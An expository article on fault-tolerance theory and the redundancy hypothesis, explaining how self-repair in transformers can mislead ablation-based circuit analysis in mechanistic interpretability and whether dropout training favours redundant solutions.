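# Fault-tolerance theory, redundant circuits and the interpretability of neural networks

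## Circuits, ablation and the redundancy hypothesis

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to compute reliably even though any of its parts may fail, including the parts that correct errors. John von Neumann founded the theory in the 1950s. In computers of the time, an error in one component had to be found and dealt with before the rest could continue, whereas living things keep working despite many small failures. Von Neumann's solution was to combine unreliable operations into a larger structure that performs the same operation reliably, as McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) recount in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*. This requires redundancy, meaning more components able to support a function than the function needs.

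Researchers who disable part of a trained language model often find that it still works almost as before, sometimes because other parts have changed what they do. The redundancy hypothesis is that noise during training makes networks redundant, roughly as one would expect from fault-tolerance theory, and that this redundancy explains why they survive damage. Whether this is true matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, because researchers there learn what a part does largely by disabling it and measuring what changes.

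### How a transformer adds up its answer

A language model takes a text, split into words or word fragments called tokens, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers of two types. Attention layers contain several attention heads, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, consist of neurons and work on each position separately.

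Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in, without overwriting what was there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers interact only through it. In what follows, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

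Because the stream is a sum, the score for an answer is a sum too:

$$s = w \cdot e + w \cdot c_1 + w \cdot c_2 + \dots + w \cdot c_n$$

Here $e$ is the token's initial vector, $c_i$ is the output of component $i$, and $w$ is the direction that the model's last step converts into a score for the answer. The direct effect of component $i$ is $w \cdot c_i$, the amount it adds to the score with all the other components held fixed. Real transformers also rescale the stream just before the last step, so the equation is exact only while the scale stays constant. Researchers often define $s$ as the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this logit difference more than other measures, partly because components add to it in a nearly linear way.

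The components depend on one another, although the equation makes them look independent. A later component computes its output from a stream that already contains the earlier outputs, so a change to $c_1$ can change $c_2$ and everything after it.

### A network with four components

A hypothetical network with four components, A, B, C and D, can illustrate the standard measurements. Its score is the margin by which the right answer leads a wrong one. A and D depend only on the input. B and C come later and depend on A.

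On the prompt under study, A writes 2 and D writes 1. B writes 1 if A's output is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. C always writes minus a quarter of A's output. The intact score is 2 + 0 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Over the whole collection, A writes 2 on three-quarters of the prompts and −2 on the rest, so its average output is 1.

To ablate a component is to replace its output and let the rest of the network run on. Zero ablation puts in a zero, mean ablation puts in the component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation puts in the value that the component took on some other prompt, the donor. Applied to A, with a donor on which A wrote −2, they give this:

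| State of A | A | B | C | D | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| Resample ablation | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2.0 |

Mean ablation does more damage than zero ablation here even though it alters A by less, because an output of 1 is still high enough to keep B silent. Resampling from a donor on which A also wrote 2 would have changed nothing. So the effect of ablating A depends on what replaces its output, and the same is true in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy. They explained that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the usual average. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. Heimersheim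 and Nanda generally prefer resampling, because a well-chosen donor isolates one difference between two prompts and tends to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

The total effect is the change in the score when one sets A to its new value and recomputes everything downstream. The direct effect is the change when one sets A to its new value but holds every other component at its output from the intact run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets out both quantities in the notation of causal inference. Under zero ablation, deleting A lowers the score by 2 points when the other components are frozen, but by only 0.5 when they are free to respond.

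The gap between those two figures is self-repair, which is any change in later components, whatever its cause, that offsets part of an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the change in the score minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. For A that is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 points. Deleting D lowers the score by a full point, since nothing responds to D, while deleting A lowers it by only 0.5. A researcher who ranked components by zero ablation would therefore put D above A, although A contributes twice as much to the intact score.

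A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to somebody. They traced the completion "Mary" to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. To run a circuit on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it. Faithfulness is how well the isolated circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

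With zero ablation throughout, the circuit {A, D} in the invented network scores 3.0, which is more than the whole network, because it leaves out C, which lowers the score. A search that finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to have recovered everything, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as an unsolved problem. Adding C gives {A, C, D}, which scores 2.5 and is perfectly faithful on this prompt.

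The circuit {A, C, D} is still incomplete. Completeness is how far a circuit includes everything that supports the behaviour, so that little of the behaviour survives the circuit's removal. Deleting A, C and D from the full network switches B on, which leaves a score of 1, or 40% of the original. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this removal test. The original test by Wang and colleagues is stricter. It deletes the same subset from the circuit and from the full model, and requires similar scores for every subset. Deleting A alone brings {A, C, D} down to 1 but the full network only down to 2, because the circuit lacks B. The number of subsets grows exponentially with circuit size, so in practice researchers can only sample them.

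As the table shows, replacing what lies outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion and find that it contributes to faithfulness scores that favour the worse of two equally large circuits.

### Four things called redundancy

B and C are quite different, though both reduce the effect of losing A and researchers studying self-repair might count them together. An engineer would first think of redundancy as a set of identical copies running side by side, and neither B nor C fits that description.

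Suppose three copies each write 1, and a later component takes a vote, adding 2.5 to the score whenever at least two of them are on. Ablating any one copy does not change the score, but ablating two destroys the behaviour. Without the vote, the copies would write straight to the output, the residual stream would add them up, and losing one would reduce the total by a third. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction with logic gates. Any one input is enough at an OR gate, while each input contributes its own share at an ADDER gate. Copies are at least easy to see in the intact model, because all of them are active.

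A function may also lie thinly across many components. Let fifty of them write 0.05 each, for the same score of 2.5. Ablating one costs 2%, ablating ten costs 20%, and nothing compensates, so the direct and total effects agree. Whether this counts as redundancy depends on what one measures. The right answer keeps its lead until the last of the fifty is gone, so accuracy on this prompt stays perfect while the score drains away. By the score there is no spare capacity, and by accuracy there is a great deal. (An error-correcting code can also spread information widely, but it adds a procedure for reconstructing what is lost, and then a small number of failures costs nothing by either measure.)

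B is a dormant backup, a component that matters little in the intact model and much more once another component has been removed. Ablating B alone leaves the score at 2.5, but ablating it after A lowers the score from 2 to 1. Ablating a component with no function would also leave the score at 2.5. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so these measurements cannot always distinguish them, even in principle. To tell them apart, one has to remove the primary component first and then measure again.

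C is a counterweight that opposes A in the intact model and opposes it less when A weakens. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a real example, an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers a token's score when earlier components predict that token and it has already appeared in the text. Without the earlier prediction, the head has nothing to suppress. Ablating a counterweight gives the reverse of the pattern for a backup. Deleting C from the intact network raises the score to 3, while deleting it after deleting A has no effect.

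A counterweight can't do the job of the component it opposes. When A's output goes to zero, C can restore at most the half point it had been subtracting. A counterweight therefore fits the definition of redundancy poorly, but it adds to measured self-repair just as a backup does. Of the 1.5 points of self-repair in the invented network, B supplies 1 and C supplies 0.5. Only B's share is evidence of spare capacity, and the total doesn't show how much each component contributed.

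### From noise in training to misleading circuits

The redundancy hypothesis is really a chain of claims:

1. Training exposes the network to faults.
2. By fault-tolerance theory, reliable computation under such faults requires redundancy.
3. Training finds redundant solutions.
4. The redundancy appears as self-repair when researchers ablate components.
5. Self-repair misleads circuit analysis.

Each of these could be false while its neighbours are true.

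Most of these faults are deliberate. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations, the numbers that pass between parts of the network, to zero at each training step, and is off when the model is in use. A network trained this way performs badly if it relies on any single activation. Weight perturbation adds random noise to the weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, so the network has to perform well across a range of nearby weight settings. A more severe method deletes weights. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained language models while removing random blocks of weights from the calculation to imitate unreliable hardware.

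Wang and colleagues speculated in 2022 that dropout causes backup heads, but the language model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated for ablations. Dropout may also be the wrong kind of damage to teach a model to compensate for losing an entire attention head, since it removes only scattered activations for one training step.

Von Neumann's construction assumes that every component fails at random with a fixed probability. Under that assumption, reliable computation requires redundancy that grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size, and it is possible only if the failure rate is below a threshold, according to a summary in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026). After training, a language model running on ordinary chips has no such failures, and it only has to predict well on average,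 which is a looser requirement than producing a correct result on every run.

Even if redundancy would help, training has to find it. There is some encouraging evidence from small systems. In their 2023 experiments, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang evolved tiny networks of logic functions under noise, and most runs arrived at error-correcting codes. Gradient descent on a language model is a different kind of search, however, and spare copies have to compete for space. Part of the competition comes from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as being in French. In superposition, features overlap, and each interferes with the reading of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this effect in small networks whose features are sparse, meaning seldom present. Superposition could plausibly both hinder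 and favor redundancy, because it fills the space that copies would occupy but also creates interference, a kind of noise that redundancy could help to suppress.

Surviving the loss of one head is much narrower than general fault tolerance, which ordinary training does not necessarily produce. In the 2026 experiments on language models, networks trained without faults deteriorated quickly once blocks of weights began to fail, while those trained with the faults held up.

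Redundancy and self-repair can each occur without the other. Three copies under a majority vote are redundant, but Rushing and Nanda's formula gives them no self-repair, because no copy has a direct effect on the answer and removing one doesn't change the score. C produces self-repair without redundancy.

How much self-repair misleads researchers depends on its size and on their method. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that compensation is usually partial, so ablating an important component still tends to have a noticeable effect, though one that understates the component's importance. Comparing direct with total effects, or ablating components in groups, will reveal some of what single ablations miss.

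This last claim also does not depend on how the compensation arose. B distorts the measured importance of A in the same way whether the compensation came from dropout, some other training pressure or accident. Showing that dropout was not responsible would therefore not make single ablations more trustworthy, and a misleading ablation is not by itself evidence that noise shaped the network.

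## What fault-tolerance theorems prove about unreliable components

The claim that reliable computation under faults requires redundancy is the only step in this argument that mathematicians can settle by proof. They have proved several versions, whose assumptions fit trained networks to varying degrees.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), von Neumann considered machines made of gates, each of which computes a simple function of a few bits. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Each gate gives the wrong bit with some fixed probability $p$, independently of the others, and the problem is to build a network that still gives the right answer with high probability on every input. Without protection, errors accumulate. If 100 gates work one after another and each fails 1% of the time, the last bit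 is wrong 43% of the time, close to the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

### Voting with faulty voters

An obvious remedy is to compute every result three times and take a vote. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently, then a perfect voter errs only when at least two copies do, which has probability $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$. For $\eta = 0.01$ that is about 0.0003. But the voter is a gate too. If it fails with probability $p$, the error after the vote is

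$$\eta' = p + (1 - 2p)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

and with $p = 0.01$ this comes to 0.0103. Nearly all of the remaining error is the voter's own, and the outcome is slightly worse than a single unprotected gate.

Voting is still useful because it stops errors from accumulating. If three results, each with an error probability of 0.0103, go into another vote, the output again has an error probability of 0.0103. For this to work over a long computation, the voters must be replicated too. Three voters each read all three copies, and each sends its output to its own copy of the next gate. A faulty voter then corrupts only one copy, and the next round of votes corrects the error.

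Suppose the chain of 100 gates runs in three such lanes, with gates and voters all failing 1% of the time. The majority goes wrong with probability 0.0012 at each step, and at the end it is wrong about 10% of the time instead of 43%. With five lanes, and five-input voters that also fail 1% of the time, it is wrong at the end less than 1% of the time. Each further pair of lanes divides the error per step by about fifteen, so a computation fifteen times as long needs only one more pair. Logarithms appear throughout the theory because the number of lanes needed grows with the logarithm of the computation's length.

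Von Neumann's first proof used far more gates. The formula above holds only if the three inputs to a vote fail independently, so he tripled the whole preceding network at every step to guarantee independence. The number of gates then roughly triples with each step of depth, so protecting a computation ten gates deep takes about 59,000 gates. He called the procedure impractical, and it works only for $p$ below 0.0073.

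His second construction, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same bit. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and as 0 if at most 7% are. The circuit alternates between executive and restoring stages. An executive stage performs the computation wire by wire, and the errors of two input bundles can add up. A restoring stage then shuffles the wires and passes them in small groups through further gates, which brings a mostly-on bundle closer to fully on. With perfect three-input majority gates, one pass reduces the share of wrong wires in a bundle from 20% to 10.4%, and a second reduces it to 3%. The shuffling is needed because wires from the same gate share its errors, so a vote among them would not correct those errors.

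With NAND gates, this scheme tolerates a failure rate of up to 0.0107. At a rate of 0.005, an operation malfunctions about 3 times in 100 with bundles of 1,000 wires, and a few times in 10 billion with bundles of 10,000. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2016) say in *Defect tolerance* that the model has had few practical applications because this much redundancy is prohibitive.

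### Thresholds and overhead

The modern definition keeps the alternation of computing and correcting and asks how the cost grows. In the version of Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, fault tolerance means that one can simulate a computation of $N$ perfect gates, with probability of error at most $\epsilon$, using on the order of

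$$N \log^b(N/\epsilon)$$

faulty gates, where $b$ is a constant. This has to hold for every failure rate below some threshold $p_0$ that depends neither on $N$ nor on the depth of the computation. The ratio $N/\epsilon$ appears because $N$ steps can keep the total risk down to $\epsilon$ only if each fails with a probability of around $\epsilon/N$. The growth is slow. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, going from a thousand gates to a million multiplies $\log(N/\epsilon)$ by only 1.6.

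Error correction alone is a weaker notion, since it repairs a damaged state with parts that never fail.

Where the threshold lies depends on the gates and on the wiring. The sharpest results are for formulas, which are networks where each gate sends its output to only one other gate, so that a result needed in two places has to be computed twice. For formulas of two-input NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the threshold is exactly

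$$p_0 = \frac{3 - \sqrt{7}}{4} \approx 0.089$$

Every Boolean function has a reliable formula below this value, but above it no formula can reliably compute a function that depends on more than one input. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) lists 1/6 as the known threshold for three-input gates.

The change is abrupt because the two stable signal levels, one for 0 and the other for 1, merge at the threshold. To clean up a noisy bit, Evans and Pippenger feed four copies of it into a small tree of three NAND gates, which would return the bit unchanged if nothing failed. Below the threshold, repeated cleaning drives the signal towards one of the two levels. These levels move closer as the failure rate rises. Once they merge, repeated cleaning takes every signal to the same level, and the bit is lost. Just below the threshold,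 the signal needs many rounds of cleaning between computations, and the number of rounds grows without limit as the failure rate approaches $p_0$.

### How much redundancy is necessary

These constructions show that redundancy is enough. The redundancy hypothesis needs the converse, that nothing cheaper will do.

The parity function is 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. A circuit of perfect gates can compute the parity of $n$ bits with a gate count proportional to $n$. Dobrushin and Ortyukov claimed in 1977 that if the gates fail at a fixed rate, the count must grow at least as fast as $n \log n$. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks with Noisy Gates* (1991), Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis found two questionable steps in the proof, saw no obvious way to repair them, and gave a new argument for the same bound.

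The proof begins by moving some of the blame from gates to wires. A gate with $k$ inputs that fails with probability $p$ is statistically equivalent to one whose input wires each flip their bit with probability $p/k$ and which makes the rest of the errors itself. If an input bit enters the network over $m$ wires, all of them deliver the wrong value with probability at least $(p/k)^m$, and nothing downstream can then recover the bit. Parity is the worst case for this sort of mistake because misreading any single bit flips the answer. With $n$ bits there are $n$ chances to misread one, so $m$ has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. If the final answer may be wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the average number of wires per input bit must satisfy

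$$\bar m \ge \frac{\ln(2n) - \ln\ln\frac{1}{1 - 2\epsilon}}{\ln(k/p)}$$

If two-input gates fail 1% of the time and the final error is 1%, this bound gives at least 2.2 wires per bit for a thousand bits and 3.5 for a million. These numbers are small compared with von Neumann's bundles, but they are only lower bounds. If the gates fail 0.1% of the time, the lower bound for a thousand bits drops to 1.5.

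The argument assumes independent failures and a fixed set of gate types, each with a limited number of inputs. Pippenger and colleagues bound the average error over random inputs, so the argument does not require a correct answer on every input. This removes one worry about applying the theory to language models, which only have to do well on average.

A bigger worry is that the bound depends on the function being computed. Gál (1991) extended the result from parity to any function with high sensitivity, meaning that on some input, flipping any one of many bits would change the answer. If there are $s$ such bits, reliable computation takes at least on the order of $s \log s$ gates. The bound is weak for functions with low sensitivity, and Pippenger had already shown in 1985 that a broad class of functions needs only a constant factor of redundancy. Predicting the next word probably has fairly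 low sensitivity, since changing one word of a long text usually leaves the best continuation unchanged. Some of the subtasks that researchers study are more sensitive, such as deciding which of two names comes next.

Computing reliably with faulty components requires more depth as well as more gates. In *Reliable computation by networks in the presence of noise*, Feder (1989) proved lower bounds on how deep a reliable network must be. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so any correction stages would leave fewer layers for computation.

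### Analogue noise and the grid code

Neurons in an artificial network output real numbers, which can be slightly wrong as well as completely wrong. Zlokapa and colleagues therefore consider two types of fault. Each synapse (a connection into a neuron) fails with probability $p$ and transmits nothing, and each neuron's output carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Synaptic failures behave much like von Neumann's faults. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Replacing the majority of three with the median of three gives a fault-tolerant version of this neuron, with a fault threshold of about 3.7%.

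Gaussian noise is harder to remove by repetition because an average retains a share of every copy's error, whereas a vote discards wrong copies completely as long as they are outnumbered. Averaging $M$ copies reduces the noise only to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, so making it a hundred times smaller takes 10,000 copies. The number of copies grows as a power of the accuracy, but the definition of fault tolerance allows it to grow only as a power of the accuracy's logarithm.

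The alternative that the theorem uses comes from neuroscience. Grid cells in the mammalian brain represent an animal's position by a set of repeating patterns with different spacings. In the mathematical version, a number $x$ becomes $M$ phases,

$$\phi_j = \frac{x}{\lambda_j} \bmod 1$$

where the spacings $\lambda_j$ are whole numbers without common factors. With spacings of 3, 5 and 7, for example, the number 52 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3. The first remainder alone would also fit 1, 4, 7 and many other numbers, but among the numbers from 0 to 104 only 52 fits all three. If the network uses only a few well-separated values from the available range, the phases hold more information than is needed to tell them apart, and the surplus can correct errors.

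To decode, the network gives each candidate value $y$ the score

$$S(y) = \cos 2\pi(y/\lambda_1 - \phi_1) + \dots + \cos 2\pi(y/\lambda_M - \phi_M)$$

and picks the highest. For the right candidate the terms line up and the total grows in proportion to $M$. For a wrong one they scatter around zero, and the total grows only like $\sqrt{M}$. The chance of picking a wrong candidate therefore falls exponentially as phases are added, and the number of phases required for an error of $\epsilon$ is roughly

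$$M \approx e^{a\sigma^2}(1 + 2\sigma^2)\ln(1/\epsilon)$$

with $a$ a constant. So the cost is logarithmic in the accuracy but rises steeply with the noise.

Part of this advantage comes from rounding rather than from the grid code itself. The decoder removes small errors by choosing from a fixed list of values, whereas the average in the comparison has to preserve a continuous quantity. Averaging and then rounding to the nearest permitted value would also make mistakes exponentially rare. Rounding also helps in the same paper's supplement, where a formula of NAND gates that respond only to the signs of their inputs tolerates noise of up to $\sigma \approx 0.74$, compared with about 0.34 for gates that use the raw values. The grid code's particular strength is that it can distinguish many values without a correspondingly large number of neurons.

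The theorem is close in form to the digital one. There are nonzero thresholds $p_0$ and $\sigma_0$ such that, when both kinds of fault stay below them, about $N \log(N/\epsilon)$ faulty neurons can simulate a formula of $N$ perfect gates with error at most $\epsilon$. A version with ten spacings and 3,000 copies of each tolerates $\sigma$ of about 1.4 and synaptic failure rates of about 0.7, both above the values of about 0.5 that Zlokapa and colleagues take as realistic for the brain. They leave open whether the brain computes this way. In their construction, the designer chooses the code and the weights that implement it, so neither is learned.

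### How many neurons a given network can lose

*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) gives bounds on how many neurons in an existing network can stop working, with no retraining, before the output becomes unacceptable. The bounds hold however the network got its weights, so of these results they apply most directly to trained models.

For a network with one layer of neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1, the number of failures it can certainly survive is

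$$f \le \frac{A - a}{w}$$

where $A$ is the largest error that the user will accept, $a$ is the error of the intact network, and $w$ is the largest weight from any neuron to the output. If the user accepts an error of 0.10, the intact network achieves 0.04 and the largest weight is 0.01, then any six neurons can fail. With a largest weight of 0.07, the formula does not guarantee that the network survives even one failure.

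The network survives without voting or error correction because it was more accurate than necessary and no neuron contributed much to the answer, like the fifty small contributors in the invented example earlier. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui add that a network with the minimum number of neurons for its required accuracy cannot lose any without falling below that accuracy. Tolerance comes from over-provisioning, and their theorem gives no reason to expect that training will produce an over-provisioned network.

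The guarantee weakens quickly in deeper networks. Each later layer multiplies the worst-case error by the product of the number of working neurons, the largest weight and the steepest slope of the neuron's response. With 100 working neurons per layer, weights of up to 0.1 and a slope of at most a quarter, the error can grow by a factor of 2.5 per layer, or about 40 over four layers. The bound allows for the worst possible choice of failed neurons and input. It also assumes that each neuron's output is bounded, because no network can tolerate even one faulty neuron that can send an arbitrarily large value.

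Random failures are less damaging than worst-case ones. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the damage depends on the way neurons share the computation. When $n$ interchangeable neurons each contribute $1/n$ of an output of 1, and each fails with probability $p$, the variance of the output is about $p/n$. When one neuron produces the whole output, the variance is about $p$, however many idle neurons there are. The paper extends the first result to deep networks in which neighbouring neurons compute similar functions and failures are rare. It also proves that, without such assumptions, even estimating the average damage to within a constant error is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

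### From designed networks to trained ones

A language model in use has none of these faults, but dropout makes parts of a network fail at random during training. The theorems might therefore limit what the network can do while it trains, and any redundancy it acquired would remain in the weights afterwards.

The strength of that constraint depends on details that the classical theory treats differently. Dropout sets activations to zero, whereas faulty gates in the classical theory flip to the wrong value. Neurons also have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the lower bound for parity is strongest for gates with few. For the parity of a thousand bits, using gates that have 1,000 inputs and fail 10% of the time, the formula above requires only about 1.2 wires per bit. This figure is only indicative, since real neurons are not Boolean gates, but it suggests that noise in single activations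 may force very little duplication of larger parts.

Ablation also differs from run-time noise because the damage is permanent and everything else works perfectly. Tang and colleagues distinguish such static defects from noise because they take much less redundancy to handle. Engineers can test a chip, find the broken part and wire around it, but a trained model is not repaired this way after an ablation.

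The positive theorems are also all limited to what a designer could build. They show that suitable weights exist, but not whether gradient descent reaches them. For example, the residual stream only adds the outputs of components and doesn't take their majority, so some later component would have to learn to make the corrections that von Neumann described.

If training with noise does nevertheless produce redundancy of this kind, it should leave several traces:

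1. Redundancy should increase with the noise, all else being equal. The increase should be steepest near a threshold and may be slight well below one. Pippenger (1989), in *Invariance of Complexity Measures for Networks with Unreliable Gates*, proved for a modified failure model that changing the permitted failure rate, within limits, alters the size and depth of reliable networks by at most a constant factor.
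2. Redundancy should increase with the size of the computation, roughly as a logarithm, and most clearly on tasks like parity where every input matters.
3. A network that never met faults needs no redundancy. If it has some anyway, the cause lies elsewhere, and the dropout-free model of McGrath and colleagues may be such a case.
4. Copies should work at the same time. Reliable computation with unreliable parts "must use massive parallelism", as Gács (1986) puts it, and in none of these constructions does a spare wait for a failure before it switches on. Ablating one copy should leave the others' outputs as they were, and performance should hold steady until the majority is gone and then collapse. A dormant backup does not fit this pattern.
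5. Correction should recur between computations. Information decays wherever the machine stores it, Gács argues, and so needs active maintenance. A small disturbance added at one layer should shrink at several later points, and a single clean-up just before the output would not be enough.

The fourth prediction does not imply duplicate circuits. Copying a signal is the simplest code but seldom the most efficient. Tang and colleagues give the example of storing several bits along with one extra bit, their parity. If any one of these bits is lost, the rest determine it, although none is a copy of another. The phases of the grid code are not copies of one another either. Parts that compute are harder to protect than stored bits, because one cannot take the parity of two machines, but Tang and colleagues show that a well-chosen set of shared spares can still outperform duplication. Researchers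 who look for pairs of similar attention heads could therefore miss an efficient code. They would have a better chance of detecting one by removing many different small groups of components and checking whether the network still works after each removal.

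## Whether training should favour redundant solutions

Gradient descent will move towards fault-tolerant weights only if they lower the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. When training includes noise, the relevant loss is the average over that noise. We can therefore compare two networks that compute the same function without noise, one redundant and one not, to see which has the lower average loss under each kind of noise.

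### Dropout and shared work

Suppose that $k$ units together supply a contribution $c$ to some output, each providing $c/k$. Dropout keeps each unit with probability $q$, independently of the others. The usual implementation also divides the surviving outputs by $q$, so that the average stays at $c$. A single unit then outputs $c/(qk)$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of $(c/k)^2(1-q)/q$. Adding up $k$ independent units gives a total that falls as more units share the work, as it did for the random neuron failures described earlier:

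$$\text{variance} = \frac{(1-q)\,c^2}{qk}$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, the variance is 0.111 for one unit, 0.056 for two and 0.011 for ten. If training minimises squared error, the average loss is the squared error of the mean output plus this variance. The network with ten units therefore has the lower loss, although the two are indistinguishable without dropout.

Going from one unit to ten removes 0.1 from the loss, but going from ten to a hundred removes only another 0.01. If each extra unit also raised the loss by 0.001, say by taking space from other features, the best number of units would be about ten.

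The units also have to fail separately. If dropout removed all $k$ of them together, the variance would stay at 0.111 whatever the value of $k$. Ordinary dropout acts on single activations, and an attention head's output consists of dozens of them. A network could spread a head's computation over that head's own activations and gain most of the benefit without duplicating the computation in another head. Dropout can therefore cause sharing without creating redundancy among the components that researchers ablate.

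Language models minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token, rather than squared error. For a choice between two tokens, small fluctuations with variance $V$ in the margin raise this loss by about $\frac{1}{2}p(1-p)V$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct one. The increase is $V/8$ when the model is undecided but only about $V/200$ when it is 99% sure. The pressure to share should therefore be weakest on predictions the model already makes confidently.

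The units average their contributions, as in the earlier example of fifty small contributors, without correcting any errors. Ablating one of ten units removes a tenth of $c$.

### Equal weights and aligned neurons

The calculation assumed that the units share equally. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved that dropout leads to equal shares in a simple class of networks. These have one hidden layer of $r$ linear units, which only add and multiply by constants. The loss is squared error, the target is itself a linear function, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. Averaged over the random choices that dropout makes, the loss becomes the ordinary loss plus a penalty,

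$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \lVert u_i\rVert^2 \lVert v_i\rVert^2$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of weights into unit $i$ and $u_i$ the vector of weights out of it. The product of their lengths measures how strongly the unit acts. At every global minimum, this product is the same for all units. In a simpler version where both layers have the same weights, every local minimum has this property too, however low the dropout rate. Mianjy and colleagues also trained networks with 80 inputs and 120 outputs, and the differences between units disappeared during training, faster when they used more dropout.

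Equal strength is a weaker property than redundancy. If a network copies two inputs to two outputs using one hidden unit for each output, the two units have equal strength, but deleting either one destroys an output. If instead the target has only one direction, meaning it depends on one combination of the inputs and produces one pattern of outputs, ten hidden units will all line up with it and carry a tenth each. Their penalty is exactly the variance calculated above.

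Using three units to handle two directions is an intermediate case. The units can point 120 degrees apart, each with a strength of two-thirds, so that none is a copy of another. Deleting one cuts the signal along its direction to a third of its original size and leaves the signal at right angles to it unchanged.

Dropout produces redundancy here only if the layer has more units than the function has directions. Dropout can also free up units by simplifying the function, so redundancy for an important direction can come at the expense of a minor one. Suppose the target has two directions with strengths of 1 and 0.1, and the network has two units and a keep probability of one half. By the formula that Mianjy and colleagues derive for the optimum, both units then represent the stronger direction and the network drops the weaker one. With a keep probability of 0.9, the network retains both directions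 at somewhat reduced strength.

In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) extended the analysis to nonlinear neurons. They assumed squared error, a single output and dropout only after the last hidden layer, and found that dropout penalises each neuron's squared contribution, summed over neurons and training examples. This penalty is the same variance as before, but with nonlinear neurons it does more than equalise strength.

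Two neurons can produce a target output of 1 on each of two training examples in different ways. In a specialised solution, one neuron contributes 1 on the first example and nothing on the second, and the other does the reverse. The squared contributions, which dropout penalises, then add up to 2. If both neurons contribute one half on both examples, the fit is equally good but the sum is only 1. Whenever neurons respond in different patterns, parts of their contributions cancel in the output but still add to the penalty. Dropout therefore pushes neurons towards the same pattern of response, and so towards input weights that point in the same direction. Zhang and Xu call this condensation.

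Zhang and Xu's theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a one-dimensional input that already fit the training data perfectly. If two neurons have input weights of the same sign and switch on at different points within the same gap between training examples, excluding the gaps at either end of the data, then some arbitrarily small change to the weights lowers the penalty while preserving the perfect fit. Such arrangements therefore cannot be local minima of the penalised loss, but the theorem does not guarantee that training ends with aligned neurons. With a single training example, for instance, Zhang and Xu report no alignment.

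Zhang and Xu trained networks of 1,000 neurons from starting weights so large that ordinary gradient descent hardly moves them. The input weights gathered in a few directions when they used dropout, but otherwise stayed close to their starting values. A network already trained to a low loss without dropout also moved to a solution with aligned weights when they added dropout, or only dropout's penalty term, to the training. The random noise from training on two examples at a time did not have this effect. The weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier, also pointed in fewer distinct directions when they trained it with dropout.

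Zhang and Xu present condensation, in which neurons in a layer align, as a way of reducing complexity, since the network is then equivalent to a narrower one. Condensation also creates redundancy, because many neurons compute each of the few functions that remain. The layer becomes both simpler and harder to damage. But these neurons are all in one layer, and the network sums their outputs instead of taking a vote. Extending the point to duplicate attention heads would take a separate argument.

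### Dropout in very wide networks

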